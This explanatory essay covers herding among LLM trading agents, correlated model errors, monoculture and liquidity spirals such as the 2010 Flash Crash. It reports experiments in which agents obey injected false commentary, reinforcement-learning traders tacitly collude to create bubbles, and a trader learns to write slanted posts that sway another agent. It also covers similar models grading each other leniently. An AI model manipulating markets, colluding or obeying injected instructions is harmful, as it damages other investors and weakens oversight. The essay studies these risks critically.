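Two agents can make the same trade without exchanging messages or watching each other's orders. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let 200 LLM agents trade at live US share prices for seven trading days in October 2026. Each agent had its own $100,000 practice account, and its orders did not affect real prices. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each model, one group of ten agents worked in isolation, while the agents in four other groups could read one another's posts or notes.

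All ten isolated Opus agents bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, five of them at the same price in the same second as the market opened. Every Opus agent in the other four groups bought TSMC too, and someone who looked only at those groups could easily have concluded that the agents were copying one another. Fayaz and colleagues therefore argue that a test for herding needs an isolated group, and that only similarity beyond that group's level can count as herding.

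By that standard, communication mattered for some models. Pairs of isolated DeepSeek agents held an average of 14 percent of their money in the same investments, excluding an index fund that the instructions presented as a neutral choice. In the DeepSeek groups that communicated, the overlap was 30 to 40 percent. For Opus, it was 18 percent in isolation, 15 and 16 percent in two groups with a team score, and 31 percent in a group whose members competed. Each model had only one group of each kind, so chance may explain some of these differences.

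### What separate agents have in common

Agents with different owners can read the same news, run on the same model, follow the same instructions, and have similar positions or limits. Of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 14 read news and 12 run on OpenAI's GPT-4 family. These counts don't show what retail customers use.

The agents in the October experiment had the same instructions, tools, starting money and morning schedule. They also delegated research to other agents, which ran on the same models regardless of the trading agent's own model. When two agents in a communicating group started within a minute of each other, neither could see the other's new post, but their posts shared a new phrase of at least eight words in 14 percent of cases. Fayaz and colleagues attribute this to identical research results and templates.

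Similar positions can produce similar trades even if every agent uses a different model. Suppose a thousand customers buy the same share at about $50, and each tells an agent to sell after a 10 percent loss. All their orders will trigger at about $45. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on LLM trading agents, lists simultaneous stop-loss sales among the risks of similar agents, but describes the mechanism only as plausible.

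### Why adding agents doesn't remove a shared error

Suppose N agents each place an order, and each order differs from the correct one by some error. The errors vary from one situation to the next, for example from headline to headline, with variance σ². The correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The covariance of two errors is then ρσ². To find the variance of the average error ē, we add up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances and divide by N²:

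Var(ē) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks as the number of agents grows, because the independent parts of their errors cancel out. The term ρσ² doesn't depend on N, so adding agents can't bring the sum of the two terms below ρσ².

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, used this formula to study LLM traders. They estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, so the correlation is 0.010/0.021, or about 0.48. If the errors were independent, their average would have a variance of σ²/N. Dividing σ² by the actual variance therefore gives the number of independent agents that the group is worth:

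N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Agents | Variance if independent | Variance with ρ = 0.48 | Worth how many independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 | 1.9 |
| 400 | 0.00005 | 0.0100 | 2.1 |

The number can never exceed 1/ρ, so even a million such agents would be worth only about two independent ones.

In the earlier example of 400 agents that each have a 5 percent chance of selling on a fake headline, the average number of sellers stays at 20 when decisions are correlated, but the spread around it widens. The standard deviation is about 4 agents if they decide independently, 60 if the correlation ρ is 0.48, and 87 if they always act together.

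### Do better models trade more alike?

The figures of 0.021 and 0.010 come from an experiment in which seven models responded to 64 invented market situations. The situations differed in the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent price trend, volatility, and analysts' views. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers for each model and situation, and then split each order into two parts:

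a = λG + r

Here a is the order, G is the fundamental value minus the price, and λ measures how strongly the model usually responds to that gap. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, λG is the part of the order due to the $20 gap. The remainder, r, is the model's response to everything else, such as trends and analysts' opinions. The variance and correlation above refer to r.

The more capable two models were, the more strongly their remainders were correlated. The researchers measured capability with a ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots and with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Capability and whether the two models came from the same company together explained 48 percent of the variation between pairs using the ranking and 58 percent using MMLU-Pro. Sharing a company made no statistically significant difference.

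The evidence is weaker than it looks, because seven models make only 21 pairs and each model belongs to six of them. One unusual model can therefore affect six data points, while an ordinary significance test treats all 21 as independent. A model's capability rank also depends on the measure used. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano is second from the bottom of the researchers' list on MMLU-Pro but third from the top on the chatbot ranking. That list contains eight models, mostly small or inexpensive versions, although the text describes an experiment with seven.

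Treating r as an error is also a problem because, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge, r can include well-reasoned responses. If several models sell because analysts are gloomy, their remainders are correlated, but selling may be sensible. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, and random variation lowers the correlation between their remainders. Better models might therefore look more alike only because they use the same information more consistently.

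Even if the correlation rises with capability, the floor may not, because it is the product of ρ and σ². If a better generation of models has a ρ of 0.5 instead of 0.3, but a σ² of 0.015 instead of 0.030, the floor falls from 0.009 to 0.0075 even though their errors are more correlated. Ross and colleagues recognise that the outcome depends on which change is larger, but they report a single floor for all their models, so their evidence doesn't show that better models have a higher floor.

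### Sound information and false commentary

For their second experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one share over 100 rounds. Its fundamental value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. LLM agents traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The agents saw recent prices, their own holdings and a noisy estimate of the fundamental value. After each round, the price changed by

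δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / N

where N is the number of traders and δ measures how sensitive the price is to their orders. A high δ represents a market with little liquidity. The LLM agents in any one market all ran on the same model, which was Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

As LLM agents replaced the random traders, the price stayed closer to the fundamental value. When only LLM agents traded, the average distance from that value was 1.33 for Gemini, 1.69 for Haiku and 2.10 for Sonnet. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders for a given gap between price and value. Acting alike is useful here because all the agents push the price toward the fundamental value. But random traders are easy to improve on, and the agents received estimates centred on the share's true value, which no real investor does.

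Something similar may be happening in real markets. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) cites work by Didisheim and colleagues on a strategy that trades on a language model's analysis of news articles. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, measured over five-year periods, fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 in the years after 2018, when such models became widely available. Didisheim and colleagues think profits fell because more investors now use language models to read the news, but other improvements in trading technology could have had the same effect. Even if their explanation is right, the lower profits would show only that investors react alike to genuine news, not that they make the same mistakes.

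The third experiment added false commentary to the simulated market. Every agent received eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate of fundamental value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling it to use a lower one. When only LLM agents traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Every order had moved the price towards the fundamental value when the comments were ordinary, but with false comments only 68 percent of Gemini's orders did, 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's.

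This result shows how far a price can go wrong when every agent accepts the same false valuation, but not how often separate agents would come to share one, because Ross and colleagues deliberately gave it to all of them. The comments also told the agents what to do, so they resemble a prompt injection more than a news headline. Obedience alone would be enough to cause a large error, because an agent that takes 27.5 percent off a value of 100 will want to sell at any price above 72.50.

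The market had no one who knew the comments were false and could buy the underpriced shares. In the United Airlines case, by contrast, buyers reversed more than half of the fall before any denial appeared. The false commentary also continued in every round, whereas most hoaxes are soon contradicted.

A better test of correlation would give some agents false comments that are too pessimistic and others false comments that are too optimistic. If the pricing error then largely disappeared, most of the original error would have come from the agents being wrong in the same direction. Ross and colleagues changed the proportion of LLM agents but not the total number of traders, so the market experiments don't test the formula's prediction about larger populations. They ran each version of the market only three times with false commentary and five times without it.

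### Monoculture and shared errors outside trading

Much of the theory of monoculture concerns hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms then hire in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next name on the same list. Its own ranking would give it fresh evidence about the remaining applicants, which might correct a mistake in the algorithm's list.

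Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under certain conditions, each of two firms does better by using the same algorithm to rank applicants, but both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The algorithm must be more accurate than the firms' own rankings, but not by too much, since two firms with a perfect list would hire the two best applicants. Monoculture can therefore do harm even without a hoax or any other shock. But *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies another hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

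Such models assume that users of one algorithm share its errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different LLMs also make the same errors, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would also agree on those more often than chance.

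More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern among 130 models. They started from a measure that removes the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

In the simplest version, c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if they were independent. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would match on 82 percent of questions if they were independent (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually match on 91 percent, κ is 0.5. The version that Goel and colleagues used also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They compared only models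 from different developers, so a common developer can't explain the trend.

These studies support the claim that better models make more similar mistakes, and they cover far more models than the trading experiment. But a wrong exam answer is a mistake of knowledge or reasoning, while a model that sells on a false headline may have reasoned well from a false premise. Better reasoning can reduce exam mistakes without making the headline any easier to refute.

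Similar errors also make it harder for one model to check another. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. An owner who asks a second model to approve a trading agent's trades may therefore get less protection than expected.

Forecasting is closer to trading than answering exam questions is. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The three models come from different companies, so switching providers seems to bring little independence.

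However, the way Spiro measures errors makes high correlations likely. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so both models' errors contain the same outcome. If two forecasters picked numbers at random between 40 and 60 percent, and half the questions resolved yes, their forecasts would be unrelated but their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99. Part of the 0.77 may therefore reflect events that were hard to predict rather than a bias the models share.

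### Does it help to mix models?

Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated behaviour, but their evidence for this is very weak. Their list has eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If the seven models in the experiment came from this list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider, so even a substantial effect of sharing a provider could easily go undetected.

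Kim and colleagues tested many more models and did find that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, after allowing for accuracy. The increase was 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller one. In a separate test in which 20 models rated job applicants, sharing a company had a small effect that was not statistically significant. A common provider therefore seems to matter, but less than one might expect.

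This evidence doesn't cover owners who all use exactly the same model. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet share a provider but are different models, while thousands of customers who choose the same free option in an app run copies of one model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market chose the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, no better than the 70.2 percent of a single copy working alone. Markets with 5, 20 or 40 copies were about as accurate.

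In a comparison of four small models from different developers, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. An appendix by Ross and colleagues offers a way to interpret this gap. They divide the variance of r into a part that agents of one model family share, a part that all agents share, and individual noise. Mixing families reduces only the influence of the first part. Applied to the figures from Begin and colleagues, this gives 28 percent for the family, 40 percent for everyone and 32 percent for noise. In a large population divided equally among K families, the average correlation would then be

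ρ = 0.40 + 0.28/K

With one model family, ρ is 0.68 and the whole population is equivalent to 1.5 independent agents. With four families, ρ is 0.47 and the equivalent is 2.1. Even an unlimited number of families would raise it only to 2.5. Mixing models helps, but the agents remain far from independent. A convincing headline that reaches everyone would increase the part that all agents share, so mixing would help less.

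The benefit of using different models can look larger if the concern is unanimous decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that use LLMs to rank applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. When all firms used one model, three quarters of the applicants got no interview anywhere. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20 percent got none, compared with less than 1 percent when the firms ranked applicants at random. Some of that 20 percent may be unsuitable for the job, but many applicants got an interview they would not have got if every firm had used the same model.

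Different models also made different investments in the October experiment. The ten isolated Opus agents bought TSMC, as did five isolated DeepSeek agents and two isolated Grok agents. Across all groups, the GPT-6.1 Sol agents kept an average of 82 percent of their money in the index fund, and the DeepSeek agents kept less than 1 percent there. A mixed population would therefore have bought less TSMC than an all-Opus one. But these agents were choosing investments over a week, and models may differ less when they all read the same alarming news. The three models that received identical hoaxes in the earlier experiments sometimes reacted very differently, but all three sold every time they read the Emulex press release.

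Mixing models should help most when one model has an unusual weakness, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet trading the wrong way when red meant good news. It should help least against a claim that would persuade almost any reader.

### Where the similarity comes from

Begin and colleagues trace part of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training in which a model learns to favour answers that people or another model preferred. In their comparison of models before and after this stage, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion. This training concentrates a model's choices on a few of the many possible answers, so separate copies are more likely to choose the same one.

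The comparison isolates one training stage unusually well, but the task was narrow. Each trial had 50 questions from a test of common misconceptions, and models may give the same wrong answers to such questions because they learned the same myths. The experiment therefore can't show how much preference optimisation contributes to identical reactions to financial news.

Owners can also make agents behave alike by giving them the same instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market with an order book and dividends, and used written instructions to turn LLM agents into value investors, trend followers or market makers. The agents kept to these roles even when it lost them money. One agent, told to profit from market inefficiencies, divided an expected dividend of $1.40 by an interest rate of 5 percent and valued the share at $28. With the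 price at $29, it offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50. Another copy with the same instructions and data might well make the same calculation and place a similar order.

Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models could respond alike to market conditions and amplify instability. But because agents obey their instructions, they can also act differently from one another, even when they run on the same model. After a false report pushes a price down, an agent told to follow trends would sell, while one told to invest on value would buy if it still trusted its own estimate.

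Varied instructions also reduced correlation in the betting experiment. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Varying the randomness of the copies' answers lowered it to 0.45 but reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Different roles made the copies almost as independent as different models, and an owner can change a role without paying for a second model.

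Owners have reasons both for and against choosing an unusual model or set of instructions. Ross and colleagues point out that each owner wants the most capable model, even if the market as a whole would benefit from more variety. An owner who switches to a weaker model bears the cost alone. But an owner whose agent sells at the same time as thousands of others gets a worse price, so being different has some private benefit.

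## How simultaneous selling feeds on itself in automated markets

An LLM agent that sells shares because of a false headline lowers the price for everyone else who holds them. Some of those holders then have to sell too, including some who never saw the headline and some who know it is false.

### From a falling price to forced sales

Market makers buy less during heavy selling partly because each one limits how much it can lose. Suppose a market maker is willing to risk $2,000 in a typical minute. If the price usually moves 5 cents a minute, the market maker can hold 40,000 shares. When heavy selling makes the price move 20 cents a minute, the same limit allows only 10,000. A market maker that already holds more than that has to sell, which adds to the selling it was previously absorbing.

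With fewer buying orders in the book, each sale moves the price further. This raises volatility again, and more market makers withdraw. The lower price also triggers stop-loss orders and margin calls. Investors who borrow to buy shares must keep their own money in the position, called the margin, above a set fraction of the position's value. If a loss takes them below it, the lender demands more cash, and those who can't provide it must sell.

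The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen described this loop in 2009 as a liquidity spiral. In their theory, the traders who supply liquidity depend on borrowed money, so their losses make the market less liquid, which leads to further losses. Lenders can make this worse by demanding more margin when prices become volatile, because they often can't tell a temporary fall from a lasting loss of value. They face the same difficulty when a hoax causes the fall, until someone refutes it.

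A hypothetical fund holds $100 million of one company's shares, bought with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of borrowed money. Its lender requires a margin of 20 percent, meaning the fund's own money must equal at least 20 percent of the shares' value. A false report lowers the price by 5 percent, so the shares are worth $95 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $15 million. That supports only $75 million of shares (15/0.20), so the fund must sell $20 million worth.

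Suppose each $10 million of sales lowers the price by 1 percent. The sale then takes 2 percent off the price, which costs the fund another $1.5 million on its remaining shares and forces it to sell $6 million more. In general,

next sale = s × k × P × (1/m − 1)

where s is the amount just sold, k is the fraction by which the price falls per dollar sold, P is the value of the shares the fund still holds, and m is the margin. Here each dollar of the first sale leads to 30 cents of further sales, so the spiral soon dies out. If each dollar led to more than a dollar of further sales, the spiral would accelerate.

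The table shows the final result under three assumptions. For simplicity, the fund receives the price just before each sale, and nobody else trades in response.

| Assumption | Forced sales | Total fall in price | Fund's own money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $28 million | 7.7% | $13.0 million |
| The lender raises the margin to 25 percent | $42 million | 9.0% | $12.5 million |
| Each sale moves the price three times as far | $58 million | 20.4% | $5.6 million |

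Three identical funds would each suffer the result in the last row even if liquidity stayed normal, because every sale by one fund also lowers the price for the other two. A fund's risk therefore depends on how many others have bought the same shares with borrowed money, a number the fund usually doesn't know.

A denial can't fully repair the damage. If the price recovered fully after the last row, the fund would have about $12.8 million. Nothing had happened to the company, but the fund would still have lost $7.2 million because it sold most of its shares as the price fell. Investors who haven't borrowed face no margin calls, but stop-loss orders and LLM agents that sell when prices fall can keep a fall going in the same way.

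### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented example of such a spiral is the Flash Crash of 2010. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), US share indexes were already down more than 4 percent that day, then fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes. Investors were worried about Greece's debts, and the bad news from Europe was real, so the crash didn't begin with fake news.

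In the regulators' account, the trigger was a mutual fund company, which Mother Jones (2010) identified as Waddell & Reed. The company wanted to protect its shares against a further fall. At 2:32 p.m. its program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
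| 2:41 to 2:44 | E-mini prices fall about 3 percent |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buying orders remain, under 1 percent of the morning's level; trading pauses for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and E-mini prices stabilise |
| 3:08 | E-mini prices are almost back to their level before the drop |

The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule relies on high volume being a sign of many buyers, but volume also rises when traders quickly resell what they have just bought. If 50,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. If volume doubles only because fast traders are passing the same contracts around, the program sells 9,000, even though there are no more buyers who want to hold them than before.

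High-frequency traders passed contracts around that afternoon. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that they exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds. Those trades made up about half of all volume, but the traders' combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts.

The selling spread from futures to shares through arbitrage. Traders bought E-minis, which had become cheap, and sold S&P 500 index funds or the individual shares in the index. Small investors' stop-loss orders then reached a market with very few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. E-mini prices were already recovering for much of that time, so someone whose stop-loss order executed late could lose far more than the index did.

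### How high-frequency traders behaved

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined E-mini trades with account identities for 6 May and the three days before it. Such evidence is missing for the Associated Press hoax. They classified over 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and how large their positions grew. They counted accounts that bought and sold all day but held little as intermediaries, and labelled the 16 most active of these "high-frequency traders" and the rest "market makers".

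For each group they estimated how holdings changed from second to second:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + Σ βᵢΔpₜ₋ᵢ + εₜ

Here y is the group's holdings, Δy is the change in them, and Δp is the change in price. The sum runs from the current second (i = 0) to 20 seconds earlier. ε is the error, and the other Greek letters are constants that the researchers estimated. A negative β₀ means the group tends to buy while the price falls, as one expects of a market maker. β₀ was negative for the market makers and positive for the high-frequency traders.

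Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether these relationships changed while prices were crashing. Several changed for market makers, but only one price coefficient changed significantly for high-frequency traders, and with so many coefficients, that could easily be chance.

High-frequency traders normally traded just ahead of price changes. On the three days before the crash, they accounted for 34 percent of the sales that used up waiting orders at the best buying price. Their share was 55 percent among the last 100 contracts before that price dropped, and 15 percent just after the drop. In a calm market, other traders soon replace the missing orders, but when buyers are scarce, the same behaviour uses up the remaining buy orders sooner.

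High-frequency traders also could absorb little of the selling. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and market makers never held more than 1,500. While prices fell, investors building short positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Other traders bought most of the difference, and many of them were probably selling shares at the same time. Shortly before the five-second pause, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell significantly further.

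In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. The abstract of the published version says only that these traders didn't change their trading pattern. This narrower finding is easier to defend because the researchers warn that prices and holdings affect each other and that their equation can't separate cause from effect.

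### The dispute over the cause

CME, which runs the E-mini market, rejected the emphasis on one seller. Misunderstood Finance (2010) reproduces its response. CME pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of that day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was running. It described the trades as legitimate hedging and argued that market sentiment was clear well before they began.

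The volume figures are correct but are a poor measure of the program's effect, because so much of the volume consisted of contracts that fast traders soon resold. It is better to compare the program's sales with lasting demand. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, roughly equal to the gap between long-term sellers and buyers. That was enough to matter a great deal, though the market might have absorbed it on a calmer day. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, likewise saw "no one culprit" and wrote that liquidity was already declining when the program started.

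Researchers also disagreed about basic facts, including what kinds of orders the seller placed. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex thought the seller never placed orders that would execute immediately, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen found that half were market orders.

In 2015, US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the 2010 flash crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed. If they did contribute, a false signal played a part in the crash, though it came through the order book rather than the news.

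### Similar portfolios in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, many quantitative funds, which choose shares with statistical models, lost large sums while the overall stock market moved much less. Khandani and Lo argued in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that at least one large fund had sold its portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Other funds held similar portfolios, so they lost money and had to reduce their positions too.

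These funds typically bought shares they thought were cheap and sold short shares they thought were expensive. Suppose a fund owns $10 million of share A and is short $10 million of share B, with $2.5 million of its own money. When a similar fund closes its positions, it sells A and buys back B. If this pushes A down 3 percent and B up 3 percent, the first fund loses $600,000, or 24 percent of its own money, while an index that contains both shares barely moves.

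Khandani and Lo didn't have the funds' trading records, so they simulated a simple strategy of buying shares that had recently done badly and selling short those that had done well. The strategy lost money for three days in a row and regained most of the loss on the fourth. A rapid sale of similar portfolios would produce this pattern, but the simulation can't be used to identify who started the selling.

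The funds had made similar investment choices long before that week, but this was hard to see until one of them had to exit its positions. No fake news or public announcement set off the losses. Owners of LLM agents could face the same problem, since their agents may hold the same shares for the same reasons without anyone tracking how many do.

### When algorithms steady the market

Much of the evidence on trading algorithms is favourable. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found in 2011 that algorithmic trading improved liquidity on the New York Stock Exchange, especially for large companies. They used the exchange's gradual introduction of automatic price quotes to separate the effect of algorithms from other changes. *Deep Learning to Trade* (Sangiorgi, 2025) cites work in which machine learning made share prices more informative, but also notes the concern that widespread use of similar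 strategies could make markets fragile.

Average liquidity is a poor guide to what happens in a crash, so Brogaard and colleagues (2018) studied high-frequency traders on Nasdaq during extreme price movements, defined as the largest moves over ten-second intervals. When one stock moved sharply, these traders on average bought if it was falling and sold if it was rising, which cushioned the move. When several stocks moved sharply at once, the traders took more liquidity than they supplied. The study found little evidence that high-frequency traders caused the extreme movements.

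This difference probably arises because trading firms have limited capital. A firm that trades hundreds of stocks can absorb a loss in one of them, but a fall in all of them at once uses up its capital. If so, fast traders would tend to cushion the effect of a false report about one company, but might worsen the effect of a false report about a terrorist attack or a tariff.

But hoaxes about single companies aren't milder overall. Emulex and United Airlines shares fell much further than the US share indexes did after the Associated Press tweet. An accounting scandal or bankruptcy can make one company's shares almost worthless, and those shares have far fewer waiting buyers than the whole market does. The finding also relies on data from 2008 and 2009, long before LLM agents could add many sellers who had all read the same story.

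### Fake news and trend-followers in a model

Fake news could also make a market less stable before any particular hoax occurs. Mignot, Pellizzari and Westerhoff (2024), in *Fake News and Asset Price Dynamics*, studied this possibility in a mathematical model. Investors choose between a safe asset and a risky one that pays an uncertain dividend, and fake news distorts what they believe about the dividend. When prices are at rest, the price of the risky asset is

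P = [D + F − λ(σ_d² + σ_f²)S] / r

D is the average dividend and F is the average error that fake news causes in investors' beliefs about it. σ_d² is the variance of the true dividend, and σ_f² is the extra variance from fake news. λ measures how strongly investors dislike risk, S is the number of shares per investor, and r is the interest rate.

In the main example, D is 10, F is 0, λ is 0.1, S is 1, r is 0.1 and σ_d² is 2. Without fake news, the price is (10 − 0.2)/0.1 = 98. If fake news adds 5 to the variance, the price falls to (10 − 0.7)/0.1 = 93. Fake news therefore lowers the price even when good and bad stories cancel out, because it makes the asset look riskier.

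Investors predict the price in one of two ways. Fundamentalists expect it to return to the asset's value, while trend-followers expect the latest change to continue. Working out the value costs more when there is more fake news, so more investors follow trends. With prices at rest, the share of trend-followers is

N = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(c₁σ_d² + c₂σ_f²)])

β measures how readily investors switch to the method that has done better, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs that each kind of uncertainty adds for fundamentalists. With β = 1 and both costs at 0.5, the share rises from 73 percent without fake news to 97 percent with it.

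Too many trend-followers make the price unstable. In the example, they expect a rise of $1 to lead to a further rise of $1.20, and small disturbances die out only if N, the share of trend-followers, times 1.2 is less than 1 + r, or 1.1. The market reaches this limit, about 92 percent trend-followers, when the variance from fake news is about 2.8. If the price starts further from its resting point, lasting fluctuations can begin at a variance of about 2.

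Mignot and colleagues also simulated a short campaign of bad news in a market where this variance was 2. F fell gradually from 0 to −0.19 over ten periods and returned to 0 over the next ten. By the formula, a permanent error of that size would lower the price by 0.19/0.1 = 1.9. In the simulation, the price fell from 96 to 86.71, about five times as much. It then recovered, but after the campaign ended it kept fluctuating and was on average below its old level.

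The researchers call this a flash crash, but the model's periods can't be minutes. The asset pays a dividend of about 10 percent of its price each period, which suggests that a period is closer to a year. The model is better evidence about markets with a steady supply of unreliable news than about a single hoax that someone soon denies. The researchers also assumed the costs of fundamental analysis and chose some of the other values to make the effects easy to see.

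If LLMs make it easier to check facts and value companies, they could instead reduce the share of trend-followers. The model can't show which effect is stronger, but it suggests that the damage from a hoax depends on how many traders would follow the first fall in price, as well as on how many believe the report.

### Speculators that learn to create a trend

In all the cases so far, someone other than a trading program wrote the false report. A program that profits from other traders' mistakes might also learn to cause them. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a test of this by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, who used reinforcement-learning traders in a simulated market. These traders don't use language models.

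A basic trader of this kind keeps a table of expected payoffs for every combination of situation and action. After each trade, it adjusts the matching entry towards the profit it made. It usually picks the action with the highest expected payoff but sometimes tries another, less often as it gains experience. In the researchers' first study, several such traders learned, without exchanging messages, to trade less aggressively on their information, which raised their joint profits and made prices less informative.

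The traders in the second study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), also plan how their current actions will affect later prices. They trade with trend-followers, who buy after prices rise, and arbitrageurs with limited money. In an example with invented numbers that follows the pattern in the simulations, the value of a share rises from 100 to 102. The planning traders buy heavily together and push the price to 104, trend-followers then push it to 106, and the planning traders sell to them before it returns to 102. The pattern also works in reverse, with the price falling too far.

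Such a scheme is hard to sustain without an agreement. Once the price is high, each trader would do better by selling before the others. If a trader spoils the scheme before a bubble forms, the others can do little to punish it, because there is little profit to withhold. The simulated traders still learned to cooperate by treating certain price movements as a signal to stop. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and made the market much more fragile.

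The misleading signal is the price itself, so no false text is involved. A real event or a hoax could cause the initial price movement that planners then exaggerate.

Goldstein considers the results credible for real markets because AI agents, unlike people, don't know whether they are in an experiment. But this doesn't address other differences between the simulation and a real market, which has many more competitors, who change their strategies while a program is still learning, and where trial and error costs money. Goldstein acknowledges that nobody has data on which market participants use which algorithms, so it is unknown whether anything similar has happened outside a simulation.

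### A trading agent that writes its own posts

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a reinforcement-learning trader control of a language model. About every 30 seconds, the trader chose an order and a sentiment, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small Llama model then wrote a social media post with that sentiment. The trader's only goal was to increase its portfolio's value, and it received no information about the purpose of the posts.

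Another agent, the follower, read a sample of posts about once a minute. A separate program classified them as positive, neutral or negative, and the follower bought or sold accordingly. Both agents traded in a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight companies and one index fund on five days, and the posts stayed offline.

Byrd compared this set-up with one in which the trader couldn't post. When it could post, its average profit was 50 percent higher and the follower's losses were 14 percent larger. He concludes that the trader learned to slant its posts so that the follower's trades would move prices in the trader's favour.

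The dollar amounts weaken this explanation. Averaged over the nine securities, the trader's daily profit rose from about $533 to $803, but the follower's daily loss grew only from about $17 to $20, so the trader didn't take its extra $270 from the follower. The money could have come from the replayed orders if the follower's trades moved prices, but those orders are historical and can't react as real traders would.

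The difference could also be due to chance. Each average comes from 180 trials, and profits varied so much that the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors if the trials are independent. Both set-ups used the same days, so a day-by-day comparison might give a clearer answer, but Byrd doesn't report one. For two of the nine securities, Google and Palantir, the trader did worse with posts than without them.

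The results also come from the same hour of data the trader had learned from, and the follower could never learn to distrust the posts. Byrd suggests replacing the follower with an agent that can. The experiment shows how an owner could end up with a manipulative agent without asking for one, but it is weak evidence that the trader learned to manipulate.

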